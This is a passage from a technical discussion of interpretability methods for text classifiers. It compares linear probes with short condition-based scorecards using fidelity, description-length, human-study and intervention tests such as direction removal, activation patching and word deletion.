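On average, two unrelated predictors with these accuracies would agree on 81.0% of inputs. The scorecards agree with the classifier 7.8 points more often than that. Refitting their weights to the gold labels makes almost no difference to this agreement, and on three tasks the refitted scorecard matches the classifier slightly more often than the one fitted to imitate it.

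The target may still matter, because the control could hardly have shown a difference. If the toxicity classifier correctly labels the 1,800 construction examples from its own fine-tuning and makes errors at its usual rate on the other 600, its verdicts differ from the gold labels on only 87 of 2,400 examples. Even if it makes errors at that rate on all 2,400, the two sets of labels agree on 85% of examples. The refitted scorecard also still uses conditions that come from the classifier's hidden states and that Gao and colleagues selected using the classifier's verdicts.

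The inputs the classifier gets wrong are more informative, because there the verdict and the gold label always differ. The six test sets contain 281 such inputs. The published counts also make it possible to work out how often each rule matches the classifier on the other 3,019:

| Rule | Matches when the classifier is wrong | Matches when the classifier is right |
|---|---|---|
| 16 conditions, fitted to verdicts | 66.2% | 90.0% |
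| Same conditions, refitted to gold labels | 63.7% | 90.1% |
| 16 literal words, fitted to verdicts | 50.9% | 71.6% |

Both columns are necessary because a rule that was always wrong would score 100% in the first. With two labels, a rule repeats the classifier's error whenever it is wrong about the same input. The word-based scorecard is wrong so often that it repeats half of the classifier's errors, about as many as random guessing would. A probe made of the last-layer weights scores 100% in both columns.

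The verdict-fitted scorecard repeats 186 errors and the gold-fitted one 179. This difference is weak evidence that fitting to verdicts helped. The counts for the separate tasks imply that the two scorecards differ on at least nine of the 281 inputs, with eight in favour of the verdict-fitted one. An eight-to-one split has a p-value of 0.04. If the scorecards differ on two more inputs, one in favour of each, the p-value rises to 0.07.

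Since the gold-fitted scorecard repeats nearly as many errors, most of the repetition must have another source. The conditions may already contain the classifier's misreadings. If a sarcastic compliment makes *amazing* hold, any scorecard that gives *amazing* a positive weight will probably make the same mistake as the classifier. Or some texts may be ambiguous or wrongly labeled, so that any sensible rule would contradict the gold label. To test this, one could build the conditions from a second classifier, trained separately for the same task, and count how many of the first classifier's errors a scorecard using them repeats. If the number hardly fell, the errors would come from the texts rather than from this particular classifier.

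A stronger test would use a classifier with a known fault. Someone could fine-tune a model on data in which every comment about one football club is labelled toxic, as in the earlier example. Its verdicts would then differ systematically from the true labels, and only a rule fitted to the verdicts should include a condition for the club.

### Controls on the variables

A rule's fidelity also depends on its variables, and two controls show how much. In one, Gao and colleagues replaced the internal conditions with literal words, choosing the 16 best by the same ranking and fitting the same kind of scorecard. In the other, they put the candidate conditions in random order 100 times and used the first K each time. With 16 variables, the fidelities in percent are:

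| Task | Top-ranked conditions | Random conditions (median) | Literal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 98.3 | 88.3 | 92.3 |
| Formality | 95.3 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Toxicity | 90.5 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| IMDB | 89.5 | 59.0 | 69.8 |
| Sentiment | 84.3 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| Sarcasm | 75.0 | 61.3 | 66.3 |
| Mean | 88.8 | 68.3 | 71.7 |

Random internal conditions do slightly worse on average than well-chosen words, so the ranking of conditions matters as well as their source. Ranking matters less as the budget grows, especially for SMS spam, where 64 random conditions reach 96.3% fidelity and the 64 top-ranked ones reach 98.7%. High fidelity at a large budget is therefore poor evidence that a rule uses the right concepts.

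Comparing conditions with words also favors the conditions. A given word occurs in few comments, while a condition such as *hate* can hold for many different phrasings because the language model has already processed the text. In the toxicity scorecard, only 1.5% of the conditions' activations occur in comments that contain the corresponding word. When Gao and colleagues refitted the scorecards for all six tasks, mean fidelity was almost unchanged at 88.6% if they counted only activations without the word, and 63.3% if they counted only literal matches. Sixteen conditions therefore depend on far more computation than 16 words. A word-counting classifier with its full vocabulary, fitted to the same verdicts, would be a useful third comparison.

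Another danger is that a variable merely restates the verdict. Gao and colleagues' filter for prompt, task and label words removes only exact matches. For toxicity, it would let through "offensive" or a foreign word for "toxic" if either ranked high enough. Some permitted words are so close to the label that a rule using them, such as "negative if *bad*" for a sentiment classifier, explains rather little.

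Even with the end of the prompt left out, the remaining tokens could carry a provisional verdict, because the instructions come first and name the task. The model might form this verdict at punctuation marks, since they follow complete phrases. Leaving out all tokens without letters or digits, without refitting, lowered fidelity from 90.5% to 84.7% on toxicity and from 84.3% to 80.5% on sentiment. Most of the fidelity therefore doesn't depend on those tokens, though the others could also carry a provisional verdict.

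The verdict can also leak into a rule through the values of its variables, even if their names don't reveal it. Gao and colleagues trained a separate 33-million-parameter text model to predict the 16 conditions from the raw text, and used its predictions as inputs to the unchanged scorecard. On sarcasm, fidelity rose from 75.0% to 84.8%, although mistakes in the predicted conditions would be expected to lower it. It rose to 89.3% when they also trained the small model on the verdicts. With this extra training, when the predicted conditions changed the score, they moved it towards the verdict 91% of the time on average over the six tasks. In the first version of the paper, the extra training raised fidelity and made the predicted conditions less accurate on every task.

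A value called *bad* had partly come to mean "the verdict is negative". Researchers who build models around named concepts call this *leakage*. Some of the improvement may be harmless, since a predicted condition can be less noisy than the original. But Gao and colleagues also chose which version of the small model to keep based on how well it agreed with the classifier, so the verdict influenced the conditions even without the extra training. A comparison between a probe and a rule should use variables whose values are fixed before anyone looks at the verdicts. The original J-Miner conditions qualify, since the verdicts affect only which of them enter the rule.

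### The comparison in bits

Fidelity and size are in different units, so a curve can't show whether an extra point of fidelity is worth ten more variables. Description length measures both in bits. The receiver already has the hidden states, as in Voita and Titov's setup, and here it can also compute the conditions. The sender transmits a readout and then a list of the texts it gets wrong.

A dense probe has 1,024 weights and an offset, which take 8,200 bits to encode at 8 bits each. A 16-variable scorecard takes 295 bits. Specifying its 16 conditions from the largest pool of 6,550 candidates takes 159 bits, and its 16 weights and offset take another 136.

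If a readout is wrong on a share d of the texts, the list of disagreements costs about H(d) bits per text, where

H(d) = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d).

For the toxicity scorecard d is 9.5%, which costs 0.453 bits per text. The dense probe matched every verdict in the test set, so its list is taken to be empty. The sender could also skip the readout and transmit the verdicts directly, at 0.985 bits each. The total costs in bits are:

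| Number of texts | Verdicts alone | Scorecard and corrections | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 591 | 567 | 8,200 |
| 2,400 | 2,364 | 1,382 | 8,200 |
| 20,000 | 19,700 | 9,354 | 8,200 |
| 100,000 | 98,500 | 45,589 | 8,200 |

The probe starts to need fewer bits than the scorecard at about 17,500 texts, since (8,200 − 295) / 0.453 ≈ 17,500. On the 2,400 construction examples, it needs more than three times as many bits as sending the verdicts themselves. This is the same problem as fitting coin tosses with a thousand weights, measured in bits.

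The crossover depends on the scorecard's fidelity. Against a perfect probe, it comes at about 9,700 texts for sarcasm and 64,600 for SMS spam. It comes later if the probe is imperfect. If a fitted probe had 99% fidelity and the scorecard had the six-task mean of 88.8%, the crossover would come at about 18,600 texts. A moderation system that handles millions of comments is well past all these crossovers, so the probe would be the better choice for compressing its verdicts.

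The choice of 8 bits per weight is arbitrary. With 4 bits, the crossover for toxicity falls to about 8,600 texts, if the coarser weights still give the same verdicts. A researcher can test this by rounding the weights more coarsely until fidelity drops. Voita and Titov's online code avoids the choice because the receiver learns the weights from the verdicts already sent.

The table omits the bits needed to describe the vocabulary, which far outnumber those it includes. The Jacobian lens uses nine matrices of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers, which take about 75 million bits at 8 bits per number. One of Gao and colleagues' autoencoders takes about 270 million. If the sender had to transmit these, the scorecard would never take fewer bits than the probe. The plain vocabulary readout needs only parameters that the classifier already has, and its fidelity was no lower, so the lens's 75 million bits add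 only readable names.

Leaving the lens out of the complexity count is reasonable if the question is how complicated the decision is for someone who already understands the vocabulary. Another reason to leave it out is that one lens can be reused for many questions about the same classifier. The lens should be counted if the question is how complex the whole explanation is.

### The cost to a reader

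Bits do not measure how hard a rule is for a person to use. Choosing the word *hate* from a long list takes about as many bits as choosing a fragment like *pekt*, but only *hate* helps a reader. A person may also lose track of 64 conditions, though a computer can apply them as reliably as four. Koriche and colleagues cite a classic finding that people can keep about seven separate items in short-term memory, more than the four or five they can handle when the items interact.

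*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested how the form of a rule affects the people using it. Participants received sets of if-then rules and had to work out the output for an input, check a proposed output, or say whether changing the input would change the output. More complex rule sets took longer to use, and newly defined intermediate concepts slowed people down more than extra length or repeated variables did. Every condition in a J-Miner rule is a newly defined concept, so a reader has to remember that *hate* refers to a high rank in a readout somewhere in the text, which is harder than checking whether a word is present.

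A short, visible model doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight, and showed its weights to only some of them. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's weights were also worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information. Someone auditing a classifier needs to notice such mistakes, so a rule that people can apply correctly may still not help an auditor enough.

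The number of variables in a scorecard can also overstate how much a reader has to consider for one decision, because absent conditions contribute nothing. Gao and colleagues counted how many active conditions make up 90% of the total contribution to a score, ignoring signs. The median was three for sarcasm, between four and six for formality, toxicity, IMDB and sentiment, and eleven for SMS spam. On spam, one condition already gives 95% fidelity, so a reader using the 16-variable scorecard has to consider eleven promotional words to gain about three points of fidelity.

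The comparison should also count readers' mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that people work out the output of the 16-variable toxicity scorecard correctly 85% of the time and that of the four-variable one 98% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the scorecards' own errors. The scorecards' fidelities are 90.5% and 88.8%. When people apply them, these would fall to about 78% and 87%, making the shorter scorecard more faithful. An experiment to measure this would give people new comments with the values of the conditions, ask them to predict the classifier's verdict, and record how often they agree with it and how long they take. It could include the probe by showing people its total and threshold. They would probably match nearly every verdict, so the test would also need questions that can't be answered from the total, such as which change to the comment would reverse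 the decision.

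## Whether either account describes what the classifier does

A probe or a rule can match every verdict in a test set without describing how the classifier reaches them. For example, the rule "spam if *click*" matches a filter that responds only to links if the test emails containing "click" are the same ones that contain links. Finding out what a classifier uses requires intervening on it. For probes, researchers usually remove the probe's direction from the hidden state.

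### Removing a direction

Suppose a probe reads the toxicity classifier's hidden state at layer 14. A removal test has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on a comment up to layer 14 and take the hidden state h.
2. Divide the probe's weights by their length to get a vector ŵ of length 1.
3. Replace h with h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ, which has no component along the probe's direction.
4. Run the remaining layers on h′ and compare the new verdict with the old one.

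If this changes many more verdicts than removing a random direction does, the later layers use something along the probe's direction.

At the last layer, the classifier's own weights w pass this test trivially. In the earlier three-coordinate example, h = (2, −1, 2) and w = (0.4, −0.8, 0.3), so w · h = 2.2. Removing the direction gives h′ ≈ (1.01, 0.98, 1.26), and w · h′ = 0. The product becomes 0 for every comment, so the two label scores always tie. If the classifier breaks ties in favour of "non-toxic", every toxic verdict changes to non-toxic and the rest stay the same. This follows from the algebra that produced w, and would also hold for the faulty classifier that labels every comment about one football club toxic. The test is informative only at earlier layers, or for a fitted probe whose weights differ from w.

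### Readable but unused

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a small example of how a probe can read a direction that the model doesn't use. A hidden state stores the same value twice, h = (y, y), where y is +1 or −1, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). If the later layers read only the first coordinate, they can no longer recover y, but if they read only the second, their output stays the same, even though the probe predicted y perfectly.

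In a third case, the later layers add the two coordinates and check whether the sum is positive. Removing the first coordinate then changes no verdicts, although the later layers use it. So a large effect is evidence that the classifier uses the direction, but the absence of an effect is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Neither result shows whether the classifier needs the value y, because the second coordinate still contains y.

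Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, dealt with such copies by removing many directions. They fitted a probe, removed what it had found, fitted a new probe to the remainder, and repeated this until no probe was more than one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label. They applied the method to BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional hidden states, to find out which grammatical properties it uses to predict words. BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any removal, since in this experiment it could see the words it was predicting. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

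| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

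A probe can find where phrases start and end, but removing that information doesn't hurt BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information hurts them a lot, and more than removing the same number of random directions does. This comparison is much less informative for grammatical relations, because removing 738 random directions out of 768 ruins the model anyway.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction. They tested six properties, which is weak evidence about probes in general, but their phrase-boundary result shows that a property can be readable by a probe and still be unimportant for prediction. That result depends on the setting. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its training, removing information about phrase ends lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered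 it only to 57.3%.

They also checked whether the removal had taken out other information, by giving the model the correct value of the property and retraining the part that predicts words. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so that removal had taken out other information too. This check wouldn't work if the property were the classifier's verdict, because giving the model the verdict would restore its accuracy whatever else was missing.

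### Removing one direction or all of them

Removing a single direction is quicker and remains common. Jiang tested how much information this leaves behind, using small networks that had to track a running quantity, such as whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the altered hidden states. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. In a task that involved counting open brackets, one network's accuracy fell by nearly a third after the removal, but the new probe could read the count as well as the original had.

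Jiang then removed directions until no linear probe did better than chance. This lowered the accuracy of two pretrained models, fine-tuned for these tasks, by 71% and 89% in relative terms. Removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 3%.

The two methods gave opposite results for one of these models, a pretrained Mamba network on the odd-or-even task. Removing the whole subspace destroyed nearly all of the network's accuracy, but removing one direction lowered it by only 0.02%. A researcher who saw only the second result could have taken it as proof that the network ignored the information. The single direction was also a poor choice because it carried no more variance than a random one. Jiang had fitted the probe to coordinates rescaled to equal variance, and converting the weights back to the original units inflates the weights on coordinates that hardly vary.

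This makes other negative results hard to interpret. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Linear probes could recover many properties of a puzzle from the hidden states, but removing the probes' directions had about the same effect as removing random ones. The networks evidently don't depend on those directions, but they might still use the same properties through other directions.

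*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing a direction that separates true statements from false ones changed a language model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. A further experiment tested whether removing 16 of 16,384 autoencoder features would reproduce this effect. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the direction changed behaviour on 6.8% of statements. Removing 16 chosen for both alignment and strong influence on the output changed it on 12.1%, and removing random features changed it on 0.7%. A feature's alignment with a probe is therefore a poor guide to how much it contributes to the probe's effect, even when the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour.

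A refitted probe can also make information look more usable than it is. When Biloš and colleagues skipped part of the first block of TabPFNv2, the existing probe at layer 9 lost 37.6 points of accuracy, but a newly fitted probe still predicted the labels better than chance. The network's later layers, like the existing probe, are not refitted after the change, so they may be unable to use information that a new probe can read.

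For the toxicity classifier, a good removal test would start at a middle layer and alter the hidden states at every text position and at the end of the prompt, because later layers can use information from any of these positions. The researcher would have to check each refitted probe on held-out comments, since a probe with 1,025 parameters can partly fit noise. Even then, the test would miss information that a linear probe can't read. If a verdict depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, the probe may find nothing to remove at a layer just before the classifier combines them.

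### Swapping instead of removing

A removal test checks whether the classifier can work without a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts this with *activation patching*, which tests whether the information a probe has found is enough to produce the behaviour. For example, a researcher could take a non-toxic comment, change its hidden state along the probe's direction until the probe's sum equals that of a toxic comment, and see whether the verdict becomes "toxic". At the last layer, w trivially passes this test too.

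Patching can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues (2024), cited by Jiang, found that an intervention can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. Suppose the hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) is (y, 0, y), with y = 1 for toxic comments and −1 for others, and the later layers output "toxic" when 1.5h₂ + h₃ > 0. A probe with weights (1, 1, 0) matches every verdict, but only because of h₁, which the later layers ignore. Patching a non-toxic comment along the probe's direction to match a toxic one changes its state from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The later layers then compute 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and output "toxic".

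The patch worked by changing the second coordinate, which is zero for every real comment. Removing the probe's direction would have left every verdict unchanged. The two tests give different results because the patch created a hidden state that the classifier never computes from a real comment.

### Deleting the words behind a rule

Gao and colleagues tested their rules by deleting words from each input. They first identified the condition that contributed most to the scorecard's total. If that condition was *hate*, for example, they deleted the word at every position where the lens ranked "hate" in the top three at any of the layers used. According to the scorecard, this should lower the classifier's *margin* (its score for label 1 minus its score for label 0) if the condition has a positive weight, and raise it if the weight is negative.

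As a control, they deleted the same number of random words from the same text. The table gives the share of texts on which the margin moved in the predicted direction:

| Task | Texts tested | Words behind the condition | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 164 of 300 | 73.8% | 59.2% | 14.6 points |
| Sentiment | 401 of 600 | 55.6% | 46.8% | 8.8 |
| Formality | 263 of 600 | 57.0% | 46.4% | 10.7 |
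| IMDB | 482 of 600 | 51.5% | 39.0% | 12.5 |
| Toxicity | 219 of 600 | 59.4% | 37.9% | 21.5 |
| Sarcasm | 545 of 600 | 68.4% | 61.7% | 6.7 |
| Mean | | 60.9% | 48.5% | 12.45 |

The difference ranges from 6.73 to 21.46 points, and each task's 95% confidence interval lies above zero. So the words behind the strongest condition matter more to the classifier than random words. But the prediction failed on about 39% of the texts. On IMDB it was right just over half the time, and most of the advantage came from random deletions scoring below 50%.

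Random deletions did even worse on toxicity, at 37.9%. This may be because most words in a hostile comment are harmless, and deleting one leaves the hostile words more prominent. Random deletion is also a fairly easy control to beat, because many of the deleted words are ones like "the" and "of". Deleting other content words of the same kind would be a harder comparison.

The rates count only the direction of the change, so a fall in the margin from 10.4 to 10.3 counts the same as one that reverses the verdict. The test also left out more than a third of the texts, including those where no condition held, those where deletion would have removed at least half the words, and those too long for the model. On toxicity, it covered only 219 of 600 comments.

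A single deletion can also change several variables at once. Deleting "burn" from "someone should burn their office down" might switch off *hate*, *angry* and *viol* together, along with many other things the classifier computes from the word. The margin would probably fall even if the classifier didn't use the internal state that the lens labels "hate". The experiment therefore supports the claim that the rule points to relevant words, which is weaker than the claim that the classifier uses the rule's conditions to decide.

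A more direct test would change the hidden states instead of the text. The lens's score for "hate" comes from a known direction at each layer, so a researcher could remove that direction wherever the condition fires and check whether the margin falls more than it does after removing random directions. Jiang's warning about copies would still apply, but the intervention would target the variable used in the rule.

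### A more faithful output from less faithful evidence

A rule's fidelity can rise while its variables become less accurate. This happened when Gao and colleagues had a small text model, the reader, supply the conditions to the unchanged scorecard. The fidelities in percent, with and without extra training on the verdicts, were:

| Task | Original conditions | Reader's conditions | Reader also trained on verdicts |
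|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 98.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| Sentiment | 84.3 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| Formality | 95.3 | 92.3 | 95.5 |
| IMDB | 89.5 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| Toxicity | 90.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Sarcasm | 75.0 | 84.8 | 89.3 |
| Mean | 88.8 | 91.1 | 93.3 |

Training on verdicts raised mean fidelity by about two points. In the first version of the experiment, the same training also made the reader less accurate about the conditions on every task.

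The reader's mistakes were far from random. Without verdict training, its conditions corrected the scorecard on 7.0% of texts and introduced an error on 4.8%. When they changed the scorecard's total, they moved it towards the classifier's verdict 86% of the time. Mistakes unrelated to the verdict would do so at most about half the time.

The reader's training can produce this pattern even without verdicts. Most conditions hold for a minority of texts, so Gao and colleagues gave extra weight to the cases where a condition holds, in proportion to its rarity. With this weighting, the reader does best to output "yes" whenever a condition is more likely than average for that text. In the earlier example, *hate* holds for 40% of toxic comments and 5% of the others. If the two verdicts are equally common, the average rate is 22.5%. A reader that can recognize toxic comments but has no other information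 about *hate* will output "yes" for every toxic comment, since 40% is above average, and "no" for every other comment, since 5% is below it.

The reader then marks *hate* on exactly the comments that the classifier calls toxic, so the fidelity of the rule "toxic if *hate*" rises from 67.5% to 100%, even though the reader is wrong about *hate* on 60% of the toxic comments. A real reader judges each condition more accurately than this, but when unsure it will tend to rely on the overall tone of the text.

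Training on verdicts strengthens this effect because it directly encourages the reader to represent the verdict internally, and the reader uses the same representation to predict the conditions. Selecting readers by their agreement with the classifier also favours mistakes that happen to produce the classifier's verdict.

Suppose the classifier labels a comment toxic, but none of the scorecard's conditions hold in the classifier's hidden states. The reader wrongly predicts that *hate* holds, so the scorecard outputs "toxic". The output matches the classifier's, but the explanation "toxic because of *hate*" is false. With the original conditions, the scorecard would have output "non-toxic", and the mismatch would have shown an auditor that the rule had missed something.

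The scorecard doesn't seem to be the source of the high fidelity. A model of the same size, trained to output the verdict directly without any conditions, averaged 92.8% fidelity and didn't differ significantly from the verdict-trained reader on any task. The small model could evidently learn to imitate the classifier by itself, and passing its predictions through 16 named conditions made little difference to fidelity. Evaluations of such systems should therefore report the accuracy of the conditions as well as the fidelity of the output.

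### Keeping only what the rule names

If an explanation names parts of a network, researchers can test it by keeping those parts and disabling the rest. Biloš and colleagues require a faithful rule to pass this intervention test.

For TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote among labelled rows, weighted by attention at layer 9. In one published test, replacing this attention with equal attention to every row reduced the network's accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, about what it would get by always choosing the most common class. The researchers point out that this shows the attention pattern is necessary, but that other components at layers 9 to 11 may also contribute, especially when there are many classes.

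Biloš and colleagues also tried each network's rule on the others. The attention vote comes within 5 points of TabPFNv2's own accuracy but falls about 40 points short of TabICLv2's. If a rule worked equally well for any accurate network, it would probably describe the task more than the network. The vote also implies that mislabelling the rows that receive the most attention should corrupt the result, and they used this to design an attack. Even so, they say that their rules are simple descriptions of behaviour that a test could prove wrong, not claims about internal computation.

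The rules in *J-Miner* haven't met this standard. Meeting it would require rebuilding the classifier's hidden states from the 16 conditions alone and running the remaining layers on them, much as Le Bail and colleagues did with their 20 concepts. But each condition is a yes-or-no value pooled over ten layers and all text positions, so the conditions don't specify a hidden state. Someone would first have to decide where to write each one back and how strongly.

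### New data

Interventions on familiar texts can still miss differences that appear only on other texts. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code, and held out some types of input to test systematic generalization. They then simplified the models' internal representations by reducing their dimensions or clustering similar states. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar inputs but less well on the held-out types.

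Sometimes the original model generalized correctly where the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version did better. The second outcome is just as bad for an explanation, because someone who studied the simplified version would conclude that the model could handle inputs on which it fails. Eshbaugh's house-price experiment had a similar result. On the highest incomes, which were not in the network's training data, the linear surrogate matched the network's predictions as closely as before but predicted prices more accurately than the network did.

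Short rules are exposed to this problem because the construction data determine which variables they can contain. Suppose 1% of the construction comments (24 of 2,400) mention the football club that the faulty classifier is biased against. A condition that holds only for those comments would fall below J-Miner's 3% cut-off. If the rule matches 90% of the verdicts on other comments and 30% on those about the club, its overall fidelity is 89.4%, and the fault is almost invisible. If the club then wins a cup and 40% of new comments mention it, fidelity drops to 66%, although neither the classifier nor the rule has changed.

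Unlike the classifier's own last-layer weights, a fitted probe can also fail on new data, as it did on new combinations of concepts. To test how far a rule or fitted probe can be trusted beyond its test set, researchers can run the classifier on texts from other sources and measure fidelity separately on each source. This requires no gold labels.
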